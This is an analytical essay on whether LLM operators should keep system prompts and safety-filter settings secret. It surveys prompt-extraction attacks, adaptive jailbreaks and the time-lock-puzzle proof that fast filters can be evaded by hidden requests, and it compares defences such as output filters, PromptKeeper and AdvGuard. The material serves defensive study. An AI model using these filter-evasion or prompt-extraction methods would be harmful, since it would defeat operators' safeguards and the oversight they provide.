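Arguably, Kerckhoffs's principle can't apply to language models. It assumes a defence that works even when attackers know it fully. If no such defence exists, an operator who gives up secrecy has nothing to replace it with.

A good deal of evidence supports this view. In tests by Deep and colleagues, an adaptive attacker broke every defence that relied on the model. It also got past a pattern-matching filter that cleaned the input without relying on the model, because there were too many ways to phrase a malicious request. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) also reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against jailbreaks and planted instructions. But the defences didn't always fail completely. When Deep and colleagues combined several that relied on the model, the worst leak fell from more than 0.9 to 0.10 on their severity scale.

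Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, offer a more general reason for pessimism. They argue that much safety training makes harmful outputs less likely without making them impossible. If the original model could produce a reply *y* to a request *x*, the trained one still can:

$$P_{\text{original}}(y\mid x) > 0 \implies P_{\text{trained}}(y\mid x) > 0.$$

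A filter with a limited budget then has to catch whatever remains. In experiments that gave simple filters more queries, the rate of harmful outputs fell but levelled off above zero for every model. This is weak evidence for a permanent floor, because the experiments used keywords to identify harmful outputs. A harmless reply with the wrong words would count as harmful however good the filter was, and a few such replies could produce a floor by themselves. A permanent floor could also be too low to matter.

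Some people in Kerckhoffs's day thought a cipher was strong enough if the enemy needed three or four hours to read a message, because wartime orders soon go out of date. Kerckhoffs replied that some messages stay important for much longer, and that an enemy who has broken one message can immediately read every other message with the same key. The second point also applies to shared filters. An attacker may need weeks to find a request that gets past one filter, but can then use it immediately on every deployment with the same weakness.

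### What the cryptographers proved

In December 2025, Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* reported a mathematical result that seems to settle the matter. The result comes from *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), which studies filters that use less computation than the model they protect. Operators have good reason to use them, because a filter as large as the model could double the cost of every request.

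The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which hide a message so that nobody can read it without doing a set amount of computation. To open the kind that Ball and colleagues use, one has to take a number *r* and square it *t* times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by *n*. The result is

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n,$$

where *n* is the product of two prime numbers. With *r* = 2, *t* = 10 and *n* = 77, the ten steps give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the answer is 16.

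The puzzle's maker knows that 77 is 7 × 11 and can take a shortcut. They calculate (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, then divide 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 by 60, which leaves a remainder of 4. The answer is therefore 2<sup>4</sup> = 16, which takes two squarings instead of ten. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, nobody else can find them in a reasonable time, and the maker can choose a *t* large enough to keep a computer busy for as long as they want.

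Ball and colleagues imagine a harmful request locked in such a puzzle. The puzzle looks like a string of random numbers, so an attacker can use it in place of the random choices a program makes as it writes text. The resulting prompt reads like an innocent one. The model has enough time to recover the puzzle, solve it and follow the request. The filter has to decide sooner, and the team proved that no filter significantly faster than the model can tell these prompts from innocent ones.

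Keeping the filter secret wouldn't help, because the proof covers every filter that is fast enough, including ones the attacker doesn't know. In this construction, the attacker holds the key, which is knowledge of the primes.

The theorem shows only that *some* model exists for which filtering fails in this way. Ball and colleagues built that model for the purpose, and it searches each prompt for a hidden puzzle and obeys what it finds. They concede that this behaviour may be contrived, but mention that a weakness in Ethereum contracts also looked artificial until thieves used it in 2016 to take more than $60 million. No one has shown that a commercial model would behave this way, so the "always" in Quanta's headline goes further than the theorem. Quanta also describes a practical attack by Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues, who disguised requests with a simple code that the filters on Gemini,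 DeepSeek and Grok didn't decode but the models did. A gap in computing power between filter and model can therefore matter in real products, although one successful disguise doesn't show that every filter must fail.

The result also assumes that time-lock puzzles are secure, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved, and that the filter has no access to the model's internals. It may therefore not apply to OpenAI's filters that read a model's activations, though this doesn't show that those filters work. A separate theorem covers output filters that use even more computation than the model, but only for harm that no efficient filter can recognise in the text. None of the theorems estimates how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. They rule out a general guarantee for external filters, but such filters may still stop nearly all the attacks people actually try.

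### Robustness is hard to define and to measure

A cipher is broken if the enemy can read the message. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that there is no equally clear test for whether a language model has been broken.

Researchers studying attacks on image classifiers could limit the attacker to changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, and count an attack as successful if the classifier gave the wrong label. Even this simplified problem remains largely unsolved after a decade of work. With a language model, the attacker can write anything, and success means getting a "harmful" reply, which people define differently. For example, if a user supplies a dangerous text and asks the model to repeat it, the model has produced harmful output but the user has learned nothing.

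Searching for attacks is also harder with text than with images. With images, a program can calculate which small changes will do the most damage, and such programs do better than people. With text, Rando and colleagues found that people still did better than programs. A defence that survives every automated attack may therefore fail against an inventive person.

Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and some of these judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, even if the reply is useless. An attack that evades the filter may also evade the judge and be recorded as a failure. In the extreme case, a defence that used the same judge as its filter would get a perfect score whether or not it was any good, because it would block everything the judge labels unsafe. Companies also update their products without announcing it, so two teams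 may test different systems under the same name.

Rando and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers think preventing one kind of behaviour in all circumstances may be simpler than classifying every image correctly, and that others think a layered system that is safe with high probability may be good enough. Both views seem reasonable for particular harms, but under either one, someone still has to decide what counts as a failure and how many failures are acceptable.

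### The principle as a standard for testing

Kerckhoffs didn't ask for a perfect defence, so the lack of one is a weaker objection than it seems. His first requirement is that a cipher be undecipherable in practice, if not mathematically. He conceded that a mathematically unbreakable system was impossible under his conditions, but still insisted that the system shouldn't depend on secrecy.

Carlini and colleagues also use the principle as a rule for running tests. Testers should assume that the attacker knows everything about the defence except a properly justified secret, and should design attacks specifically against that defence. They see no reason to study attackers who don't know that a defence exists. A defence that withstands a fully informed attacker will also withstand one who knows less, but the reverse isn't true.

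Such tests would also show whether the fourth premise holds for B. Let *s*<sub>0</sub> be the attack success rate when attackers know nothing about B's configuration, *s*<sub>1</sub> the rate when they know all of it, and *r* the highest rate the operator is willing to accept. B relies on secrecy if

$$s_0 \le r < s_1.$$

In the earlier invented example, a leak raises attackers' success rate against the flagship product from 2% to 5%. If the operator can accept 6%, the product doesn't rely on secrecy, even though the leak helps attackers. If the limit is 3%, the product does rely on secrecy. If the limit is 1%, the product was too weak before the leak, and hiding the configuration would only distract from that weakness. Whether a product relies on secrecy can also depend on the harm, since an operator might accept a 5% failure rate for rude jokes but not for help with weapons.

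Measuring *s*<sub>1</sub> is the hard part, for the reasons Rando and colleagues give. Random testing is particularly bad at finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in a billion cases, while an attacker may look for that fault directly. A low result from informed testers is therefore only an estimate, and better attackers may do more damage. A high result is easier to interpret. If testers with the full configuration get through 40% of the time, the operator knows how much protection would remain after a leak and can start repairs before one happens.

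## Whether to hide or publish the configuration

Testing a product against attackers who know its configuration shows the operator how much a leak would hurt. The operator still has to decide whether to keep the configuration private, because Kerckhoffs's principle allows either choice. Some security specialists advise designing the product as though everyone can read the prompt, some advise publishing the prompt, and others advise keeping it secret as one layer of defence among several. The first recommendation is about how to build the product, so a company can follow it and still keep the prompt private.

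### Assume that everyone can read it

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. OWASP is an open community of security experts, and the entry belongs to the 2025 edition of its list of the ten main risks in applications that use language models. The reasoning has three steps:

1. Users can learn most of a prompt's rules. Even without the exact wording, they can send requests and see what the product refuses.
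2. The model doesn't enforce those rules reliably, because text from a user or a document can override them.
3. A password in the prompt, or a limit that only the prompt enforces, is therefore badly protected even before anyone leaks the text.

On this view, a leaked prompt isn't the real problem. The problem is whatever the developer was trusting the prompt to protect.

One of OWASP's examples doesn't fit this reasoning well. A bank's chatbot has a prompt that limits a customer to $5,000 in transactions a day and $10,000 in loans, and OWASP warns that attackers who learn these limits could get around them. But if the bank's payment software enforces the daily limit, knowing it doesn't help anyone exceed it. If only the chatbot enforces it, a customer who has never seen the prompt could try to persuade the chatbot to allow $6,000. OWASP also says to keep such rules confidential, shortly after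 advising developers not to consider the prompt secret. The example is a better argument for moving the limit out of the prompt.

A leak could help attackers even when the prompt contains no passwords. OWASP describes an attacker who extracts a prompt that forbids offensive content, external links and running code, then writes an injection that gets around those instructions and runs code on the system. OWASP says software outside the model should control what the model can do.

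OWASP (2026) takes the critic's point more seriously in the edition it published on August 3. The entry is now called "Hidden Context Exposure" and covers everything the developer gives the model without showing the user, including tool descriptions and policy documents that the application looks up. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security software vendor Invicti, quotes the main advice: "design under the assumption that hidden context is discoverable". According to Invicti, OWASP now treats exposure as making other risks worse, since an attacker who knows the rules can aim an injection more precisely.

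How much a leak matters depends on what was in the hidden text. *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a guide to this type of vulnerability from the training company SecureFlag, describes a support chatbot whose prompt sends customers with a particular tier code to a premium service. Someone who extracts the code can pose as a premium customer. In another case, the attacker obtains only the names and parameters of the model's tools, which reveals no password but gives the attacker specific tools to target. SecureFlag rates exposures from informational to critical. Exposure of a general rule against writing malware would presumably rate near the bottom.

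Hidden Context Exposure is eighth on the 2026 list, one place lower than its predecessor, but its rank is weak evidence of how much leaks matter. Three quarters of the ranking's weight came from a vote by practitioners and one quarter from 7,714 recorded incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The incidents came from public vulnerability databases, which may be missing many leaks because people who extract a prompt often post it online instead.

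OWASP's advice also allows some secrecy. The trade publication SC Media, in a summary produced with OWASP, reports that hidden context shouldn't be the *sole* control over who may do what, so a company could follow the advice and still hide its prompt as an extra precaution. The advice also applies only to text that the model receives. A filter's thresholds, and usually its policy, are kept elsewhere, so a company that assumes its prompt is public must still decide whether to publish them.

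### Publish it

Hall and colleagues argue for openness, which they call "security by transparency". They say that hiding a system doesn't remove its flaws, and that its builders won't find them all. Outsiders who can examine the system will find more, provided they are free to report them, and publishing the findings teaches other builders what to avoid. Programmers call this the "many eyes" theory. Hall and colleagues also appeal to public trust, arguing that people who can't judge a technology for themselves, and can't avoid using it, still benefit when others can check it.

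Their best example is cryptography. The US standards agency NIST holds competitions for new cryptographic methods in which every candidate's design must be public. Companies then use the winning methods in products whose wider design they keep secret. Another example is anonymised personal data. Companies and governments released supposedly anonymous records, and sceptics warned that this was unsafe. Practice changed only after researchers demonstrated publicly that they could identify people in the data.

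The main objection to publishing the configuration is that attackers can read it too. Hall and colleagues concede that hiding a well-built system can slow attackers down, but argue that secrecy gives its owner a false sense of security and tends to produce weaker designs in the long run. They don't think a company must disclose every detail, or disclose everything to everyone at once. The usual practice in computer security is to report a flaw to the company privately, then publish it after allowing time for a fix.

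Hall and colleagues also describe a difficulty they think has no good parallel in ordinary security. Once people know which measure decides an outcome, they start to game it. If a company published exactly how its filter scores requests, a user could reword a harmful request until its score fell below the threshold. But a researcher who can't see the scoring can't properly check the filter for bias or gaps. Hall and colleagues see important benefits in openness about such measures, but admit it could make a system less useful. One compromise would be to give selected researchers the details first, which resembles the delayed disclosure they recommend for flaws.

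### Do readers find faults in prompts?

Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier, who has pointed out that open code is safer because of "many eyes" only if people actually study it and its developers fix faults promptly. No published study seems to have tested whether this happens with prompts.

Published prompts have readers, such as Willison, who tracks changes in Anthropic's, but noticing a change is different from finding a fault and getting it fixed. The Opus 5 prompt provides one small test, because its quotation from Fable's launch post names the wrong model for redirected cybersecurity requests. Anthropic published the passage on July 24 and revised the prompt on October 30 and November 9. The error was still there after the second revision, 108 days after publication. Perhaps nobody reported it, or Anthropic considered it harmless. One minor error can't refute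 the theory, but it shows that a fault can survive months of publication and two revisions.

Faults in a prompt are also harder to spot than faults in code. A programmer can often trace what a line of code will do, while someone reading a prompt has to guess how the model will respond to it. For example, only testing would show whether a model told "Do not recommend doses" also refuses to read out the dose printed on a packet. Readers of a published chat prompt can run such tests in the app, but they may not be able to tell whether a fault comes from the prompt or from the model's training.

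Outsiders have had more success finding flaws in systems they could attack but not read. The bug-bounty programme for Anthropic's first filters exposed an implementation error, and Amazon's researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Neither discovery seems to have needed a published prompt. Permission to test the product helped, as did a company ready to act on the results. Hall and colleagues note that the terms of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage such research. A company that wants more scrutiny might therefore get more by changing those terms than by publishing another prompt.

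The argument from public trust is stronger for prompts. Users can't fix a prompt, but they may reasonably want to know what a company has told the model to do when they ask about medicine or an election. Publishing the prompt tells them this only if the product uses the published text. There is some evidence that Anthropic's products do, since four of the five leaked Claude files that Patsakis and colleagues checked contained most of the published prompt.

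### What companies publish

Companies don't follow any of the three positions consistently. Anthropic publishes some of its chat prompts but keeps its agents' prompts and its filters' thresholds private. xAI has published Grok's system prompt, and OpenAI and Google have published the source code of their coding agents, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Keeping a program's instructions secret would gain little when the program runs on the user's own computer, because users can search the installed files, as people did with Claude Code.

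In November 2026, an outsider posted a prompt for Claude Fable 5.2 that was nearly a million characters long, about 30 times the length of the one Anthropic published. The two texts seem to belong to different products, Claude Code and the chat apps, though 凤凰网 presents the difference as material that Anthropic was hiding.

Most of the longer text isn't about safety. By 凤凰网's count, definitions of 128 tools take up about 330,000 characters and 44 task guides about 428,000, together nearly 80% of the total. The definition of one tool, which displays web applications, is 37,794 characters long, more than the whole published prompt. The guides cover tasks such as booking a restaurant by phone and filing an expense claim. The rest of the text contains rules on behaviour, memory and safety.

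Some of these rules have more to do with cost than with safety. Under the posted text, Claude should not start extra agents unless the user asks, because each one has to process the context again, which is expensive. Other rules concern security. Claude must refuse to trade shares, transfer money or enter real passwords, even when the user authorises it, and must disregard messages claiming that Anthropic has lifted its restrictions. An attacker could discover most of this by trying. According to 凤凰网, commands that delete files on the user's computer fail by default until the user approves them. If the software enforces that, as the description suggests, an attacker who reads about it still can't delete those files without the user's approval.

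By OWASP's 2026 standard, the tool definitions might be the most useful part for an attacker, since they show what the agent can do and what information each tool accepts. They also look the least like safety rules, so a company that reviewed only its safety instructions before deciding what to publish could overlook them.

凤凰网 also reports an almost eightfold increase from the leaked prompt for Fable 5, which had 120,000 characters five months earlier. The prompt may have grown that much, since the number of tools rose from 46 to 128 between the two latest leaks. But the earlier leak may have been less complete or come from a different product. A fair measure of what Anthropic withholds would compare the published chat prompt with one extracted from the same app on the same day, with the same features switched on.

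### Keep it secret as one layer

Many practitioners think the slogan against security by obscurity goes too far. *Escaping the crowded echo chamber*, an essay by a software developer, argues that obscurity is bad only when it is the sole protection. According to the essay, obscurity makes an attack take more time or money, which makes attackers more likely to give up or choose an easier target. It concludes that anyone who has already secured a system properly should also hide its workings.

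The best example is the developer's own website. In 2015 it ran on WordPress, a popular publishing system, with an add-on that let attackers copy the site's database. Automated attacks looked for a table with the standard name, wp_users. The developer had given the table an unusual name, so the standard attack failed, and a patch closed the hole a few days later. An attacker who targeted that site specifically could have found the new name, but nobody did before the patch.

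The essay also gives an example of obscurity failing. Valve, the maker of Counter-Strike: Global Offensive, removes readable function names from its programs to hinder cheat developers. It once left these names in an update for Apple computers by mistake. Valve soon reissued the update without them, but cheat developers had already begun to use what they had learned. If the Apple and Windows versions shared most of their code, as versions of a game usually do, a slip in one would have exposed much of the other. Likewise, when a company's AI products share a prompt, a leak from one exposes the prompt used in the others.

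Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, makes a more theoretical argument based on what attackers and defenders know about each other. In standard security theory, the attacker can probe the system, but the defender can't study the attacker. Pavlovic thinks this is why attackers seem to have the advantage, and illustrates the point with a game. Attacker and defender each control a territory with a border of fixed length and have equal forces to spread along it. The defender loses if their territory shrinks below a certain area. Each player can see the opponent's next move only if it falls on a straight line between any two places the player controls.

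A cautious defender chooses a circle, since no other shape encloses more area. With a border of length *L*, the area is

$$\frac{L^2}{4\pi},$$

or about 127 for a border of 40. The attacker then surrounds the circle, sees where the defence is thinnest and pushes there. If the attacker manages to cut the territory into two equal circles, each has a border of 20, and their combined area is only about 64. The defender does better by giving up a little ground to lure the attacker in. The attacker's moves then fall within the defender's range, and the defender can anticipate them. Pavlovic concludes that the defender wins in the long run, if they had enough territory to begin with and the attacker keeps taking the bait.

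This is an argument for watching attackers more than for hiding a prompt. An AI company could apply it by monitoring accounts that probe its products, whether or not the prompt is public. The second half of Pavlovic's paper is even further from a defence of secrecy, because it assumes that attackers can read the system's code. What protects the system there is the difficulty of inventing an attack. Pavlovic measures this by the time that a program needs to turn a description of the system *S* into a working attack *A*:

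$$\mathcal{D}(S,A) = \min_{p \in P} T(p,S),$$

where *P* is the set of the shortest programs that can do the job and *T* is the number of steps that one of them takes. A system is "logically secure" if this number is large for every possible attack. The idea remains a sketch, and nobody can easily calculate the number for a real product. AI has probably made it smaller for many systems, since agents such as JustAsk now devise and adapt attacks without human help.

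Pavlovic discusses actual secrecy in the case of DVDs. Manufacturers encrypted the films to prevent copying, but every disc had to carry the key because players needed it to show the film. The protection depended on users not knowing where to look. Once someone had worked out where to look, the same method opened other discs. Pavlovic remarks that this kind of obscurity wears out from time to time, and that its owners have to renew it with new technical measures or lawsuits. A system prompt has a similar weakness, because the operator has to give the model the text that the operator wants to hide.

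### How long the secret lasts

The argument for secrecy as one layer of defense depends on its delaying attackers. One reader of the developer's essay comments that moving a service away from its usual network port won't stop a determined attacker, but gives the operator time to install a fix when someone discovers a new flaw. When several AI products share a configuration, the delay ends for all of them once one product leaks it.

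Suppose that product *i* leaks at an average rate of λ<sub>i</sub> times a month, independently of the others. The average time until the first leak from *m* products is then

$$E[T] = \frac{1}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots + \lambda_m}.$$

To take some invented figures, a flagship product that would leak once in 24 months can expect to keep its secret for two years. If it shares its configuration with one product that leaks every six months and another that leaks every month, the expected delay falls to

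$$\frac{1}{\tfrac{1}{24} + \tfrac{1}{6} + 1} \approx 0.83 \text{ months},$$

or about 25 days. Giving the leakiest product a configuration of its own would raise this to 4.8 months.

The company could also change the configuration regularly. If it does so every *R* months, and λ is the combined rate of leaks, the configuration is secret for this share of the time on average:

$$\frac{1-e^{-\lambda R}}{\lambda R}.$$

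When all three products share the configuration, the figure is 27% if the configuration changes every three months and 87% if it changes every week. But changing it works only if the new version changes the rules and not just their wording.

Real delays can be much shorter than 25 days. According to 凤凰网, the long Fable 5.2 prompt appeared online a little over two hours after the model's release. This also exposed any part of it that other products shared. Two hours is hardly enough time to notice a leak, let alone write and test a replacement.

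Hiding a prompt also doesn't cost attackers very much. The developer argues in their essay that AI hasn't made obscurity useless, because Claude Opus 4.5 needed four and a half hours and about $300 to solve one difficult hacking challenge that involved analysing software. An attacker with thousands of possible targets might not pay that for each one. But Opus 4.5 is now an old model, and Zhang and colleagues needed less than a dollar to recover a prompt from GPT-4 in 2023. Only one person has to pay, because everyone else can read the prompt for free once that person posts it.

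The WordPress site was safer because its table name differed from other sites'. If a million sites had used the same unusual name, attackers would have learned it from one of them and added it to their programs. Hiding a configuration loses most of its benefit in the same way when many products use the same one. Varying it between products would restore some of that benefit, but a company with ten different safety prompts would have to test and update each one. Another reader of the essay complains that non-standard settings are hard to document and can prevent automatic upgrades.

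Secrecy makes more sense for a filter's thresholds than for a prompt. The model can't repeat them, and the company can vary them between products without writing a new policy. An outsider can still estimate them by testing, at some risk of detection. Keeping thresholds private takes very little effort, so delaying outsiders even briefly may be worthwhile. The delay from hiding a prompt is too short and uncertain for a company to rely on.

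### Trade secrets

A company may also hide its prompt for commercial reasons. Detailed instructions for a medical assistant can take months to refine, and a competitor could copy them in a minute. This can be a good reason even if the prompt has no security value. Hall and colleagues point out that software companies long made similar arguments against openness in security, and that greater openness doesn't appear to have crippled the industry.

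The best-known attempt to protect a prompt as a trade secret ended without a ruling on whether it was one. In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool that answers medical questions, sued its Canadian competitor Pathway Medical. OpenEvidence accused Pathway of posing as a medical provider in Florida and trying dozens of times to get the tool to reveal how it worked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025). Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that OpenEvidence hadn't identified a trade secret.

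Doximity, another competitor that OpenEvidence was suing, then bought Pathway. OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway case in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). It dropped the case without prejudice, which left it free to sue again, and said it would pursue the same allegations in its case against Doximity. OpenEvidence settled a third suit, against Veracity Health, about a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025).

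The Doximity case didn't resolve the question either. OpenEvidence withdrew its trade-secret claim but kept others, including computer fraud and breach of contract, according to the Taiwanese news report *醫療 AI 數據竊取疑雲落幕 OpenEvidence、Doximity 訴訟和解* (何, 2026). Doximity denied the accusations and countersued for defamation and false advertising. In January 2026 a judge allowed both sides' claims to proceed. The companies were still exchanging evidence when they settled in October. Hughes (2026) also reports the settlement in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*.

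*Will AI Upend IP?* (Gershenson and Pope, 2026) discusses what the Pathway case left open. US law doesn't protect information that others can readily obtain by proper means, and it requires the owner to take reasonable measures to keep a secret. Courts also tend to protect a product's hidden workings much more than the features its users can see. A system prompt is hard to classify because it is part of the hidden workings, but the model may recite it to any user who asks. A court would have to decide whether asking is a proper means, and whether telling the model not to reveal the prompt is a reasonable measure.

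This could give companies a legal reason to take precautions that do little for security. A confidentiality instruction might help show a court that the company tried to keep its prompt secret, even if it barely slows an attacker. But an opponent might quote OWASP's advice to argue that nobody in the industry regards a prompt as secret.

Winning such a case wouldn't undo a leak. A court can order a competitor to pay damages, but it can't retrieve a text that thousands of strangers have downloaded, and an anonymous attacker may never appear in court. Since the law doesn't protect publicly available information, a leak from a minor product could also weaken the company's claim to the same text in its flagship product.

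## Defences that hold when the configuration is known

To protect B, an operator needs to make only one of the four premises false. It can try to keep A from revealing the rules, give the two products different rules, or make B safe against people who know the rules, which is much the same as making the rules useless to attackers. Keeping the rules secret is the least dependable option, because a single complete leak undoes it.

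### Catching a reply that reveals the prompt

Telling a model not to reveal its prompt does little against a persistent attacker. PromptKeeper, which Jiang and colleagues designed, instead checks each reply before the user sees it. While a model writes a reply *r*, it gives every token a probability. PromptKeeper averages the logarithms of these probabilities:

$$M(r) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(r_i \mid p, q, r_1,\dots,r_{i-1}),$$

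where *n* is the number of tokens, *p* the hidden prompt and *q* the query. Before launch, the operator collects values of *M* for replies that the model wrote with the hidden prompt and for replies that it wrote without it. For each new reply, PromptKeeper estimates how common its value is in each collection and takes the ratio:

$$\Lambda = \frac{g_{\text{with}}(M)}{g_{\text{without}}(M)}.$$

A high ratio suggests that the reply contains information from the prompt. If a value is four times as common among replies written with the prompt, Λ is 4, and PromptKeeper rejects the reply if the cutoff is below 4. The operator sets the cutoff by choosing what share of revealing replies the test may wrongly pass. Jiang and colleagues mostly used 5%.

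When PromptKeeper rejects a reply, it has the model answer again with a dummy prompt, which is about as long as the real one but contains only general instructions. It doesn't return a refusal because that would itself reveal information. In Jiang and colleagues' example, an email assistant has a secret limit of 100 words. If PromptKeeper returned refusals, an attacker who got the assistant to repeat various guesses would see it refuse only near the right number. With the dummy prompt, the assistant repeats right and wrong guesses alike.

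Attackers tried to recover real custom GPT prompts from a small Llama model. On a scale where 100 means identical in meaning, the text they obtained had an average similarity to the true prompt of 91.0 without a defence and 73.1 with the PromptKeeper defence. Text from the same model with no prompt scored 73.2, so attackers facing PromptKeeper learned almost nothing on average. But in the worst case with PromptKeeper, similarity still reached 96.7. That worst case matters more than the average when several products share a prompt.

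Two other teams have tested PromptKeeper, with different results. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, ran two adaptive attacks against four small open-weight models protected by PromptKeeper and recovered the full prompt word for word at most 3% of the time. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, had a language model rate how much each reply revealed, from 1 to 10. With PromptKeeper, replies scored about 2.5 on two models but 5.85 on Llama 3.1. These ratings also counted partial and paraphrased leaks, which may explain some of the difference between the two studies.

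PromptKeeper also made the assistants less useful. Yang and colleagues rated its replies 4.0 to 5.6 out of 10 for usefulness, compared with 6.0 to 7.6 for defences that only add instructions to the prompt. They think PromptKeeper rejects too many harmless replies because these vary more in practice than it assumes. It may also reject too many because it learns what a revealing reply looks like from ordinary replies written with the prompt, which can follow the prompt closely without revealing it.

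PromptKeeper needs the probability of every token, which many commercial APIs don't supply. A company that runs its own model could use it, but one that rents a model usually couldn't. Yang and colleagues' own defence has a similar limit because it needs access to the inside of the model. It inserts trained numerical values after the secrecy instruction so that the model gives the instruction more weight. In their tests, it protected prompts about as well as the strongest alternatives, with usefulness more than 33% higher. Zheng and colleagues say that ProxyPrompt, which replaces the written prompt with optimised numbers, also needs access to the inside of the model.

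### Cheaper defences

Das and colleagues tested three defences that almost any developer could add, as part of a 2025 framework called SPE-LLM. One adds a secrecy instruction to the prompt, and another, the "sandwich", puts such instructions both before and after it. The remaining one is a filter in ordinary code, which replaces a reply with a standard refusal if it contains the whole prompt or a long enough piece of it. The table gives the lowest and highest share of prompts extracted across three collections of prompts and three kinds of query:

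| Model | No defence | Instruction | Sandwich | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 67–99% | 0–17% | 0–5% | 0–32% |
| Falcon 3 | 54–95% | 1–79% | 0–6% | 1–7% |
| Gemma 2 | 68–89% | 65–75% | 19–68% | 0–21% |
| GPT-4 | 46–99% | 0% | 0–1% | 0–1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29–80% | 0% | 0% | 0–2% |

The filter was the most consistent defence across models. It kept extraction below 8% in 42 of 45 combinations, and all three exceptions involved short role descriptions. A lightly reworded copy could get past the filter and still count as an extraction.

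All three defences probably look stronger in this study than they are, because its queries were fixed. In Nayan and colleagues' tests, adaptive attackers recovered the full text in 9% to 33% of cases despite a similar filter, and in 37% to 95% despite a sandwich defence.

Nayan and colleagues' own defence, AdvGuard, examines queries instead of replies. A small classifier scores each query by itself. AdvGuard also links each query to the most similar earlier one in the session. Once a linked group reaches 30 queries, it can pass the group to a second classifier that checks for repeated indirect attempts to extract the prompt. In mixed traffic, AdvGuard caught 91% to 100% of extraction queries and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of harmless ones. It added about 33 milliseconds per query.

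Attacks made up a tenth of the traffic in the test that gave AdvGuard a false-alarm rate of 3.4%. If only one query in 1,000 were an attack and AdvGuard caught every one, about 97% of the queries it flagged would be harmless. Even at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the figure would be 91%. These false alarms could annoy a lot of customers, because AdvGuard can block the rest of a session. It also keeps a separate record for each session, so an attacker who moved between three products that share a prompt would start with a clean record in each one unless the company combined the records.

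### Moving secrets and permissions into code

Operators that can't count on stopping leaks can at least keep little worth stealing in the prompt. Yang and colleagues tested 1,200 applications on six commercial platforms, and 1,064 of them (89%) leaked their prompts. About half of the leaking applications had instructions not to reveal them. Where developers couldn't confirm a leak, the team accepted text if it came back in at least seven of ten attempts and two reviewers agreed on it, so a few of the prompts may be made up.

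Of the leaked prompts, 1.6% (about 17 applications) contained access secrets such as API keys. One was a popular travel planner whose prompt contained the developer's key for a map service. Another 0.8% (about nine) contained internal rules for defending the underlying model against jailbreaks and planted instructions. Most of these were on one platform. If that platform uses the same rules in its other applications, the leaks have exposed those applications' rules too. This is the closest published case to what worries operators, although Yang and colleagues didn't test whether the rules helped anyone attack another application.

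The developer can easily fix the travel planner's problem by keeping the key on a server, where an ordinary program adds it to each request. The model sends two places and gets back a route, but never receives the key. Someone who extracts the prompt then learns only that the planner can look up routes.

Developers can also move permissions into code, like the bank's transaction limits in OWASP's example. If only managers may approve large refunds, the payment program should enforce that by checking the user's login, whatever role the user claims in the conversation. Code can also restrict tools. Yang and colleagues cite a flaw in the coding agent Windsurf that let attackers use what they had learned from its prompt to misuse a web-reading tool and send out sensitive configuration files. Strict limits on which files and addresses the tool could reach would have made that knowledge much less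 useful.

Enforcing rules with a program takes some engineering, and it works only for rules that the program can check. A program can compare a refund with a limit, but it can't easily determine whether a chemistry question is dangerous. It also can't detect that a manager's AI assistant is paying a refund because of instructions in a stranger's email. Asking the manager to confirm large payments would help with that, but it would be less convenient.

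### Nine defences against a persistent attacker

In April 2026, Deep and colleagues published the most direct comparison of defences inside and outside the model. They built an assistant whose prompt contained three secrets: an authentication token, a database ID and an escalation code. An attacking AI system sent it ten messages a round for up to 500 rounds. After each round, the attacker kept its five best attempts, rewrote them based on the replies, and tried new approaches from a library of more than 40. The assistant and the attacker both ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off.

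Each secret that appeared in a reply added 0.30 to the severity score. The assistant's name added 0.10, and each copied run of seven or more words from the prompt added 0.05. A score of 0.9 therefore usually meant that all three secrets were out. The team tested each defence until it reached that score or survived 500 rounds:

| Defence | Round at which it broke |
|---|---|
| Screening of user messages | 39 |
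| Security rules in the prompt | 49 |
| Tags marking user text as data | 84 |
| Instructions ranking the system prompt above the user | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the prompt | 277 |
| Filter on replies | Did not break |
| All of these together | Did not break |

The attacker would get almost nothing for dozens or hundreds of rounds, then nearly everything in one. The sandwich of security rules leaked only a fragment in the first 25 rounds (severity 0.05), so a short test would have made it look very strong. The reply filter alone did better than all the other defences combined, which still leaked something in 23 of 5,000 attacks.

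In further tests, the filter alone and the full combination had no leaks in 15,000 attacks, by Deep and colleagues' count. (They describe six runs of 5,000, or 30,000 in total, so 15,000 may be the number for each defence.) If *n* independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is probably below about 3/*n*, which is 0.02% for 15,000. But these attempts weren't independent, because the attacker learned from each round.

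A bigger problem with the zero is that the filter and the scoring both relied on exact matches with text from the prompt, so a reply that reworded or encoded a secret could have got past the filter and still scored zero. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both methods miss such leaks. Their result is good evidence that a filter in code stops exact copies, but it doesn't rule out other leaks.

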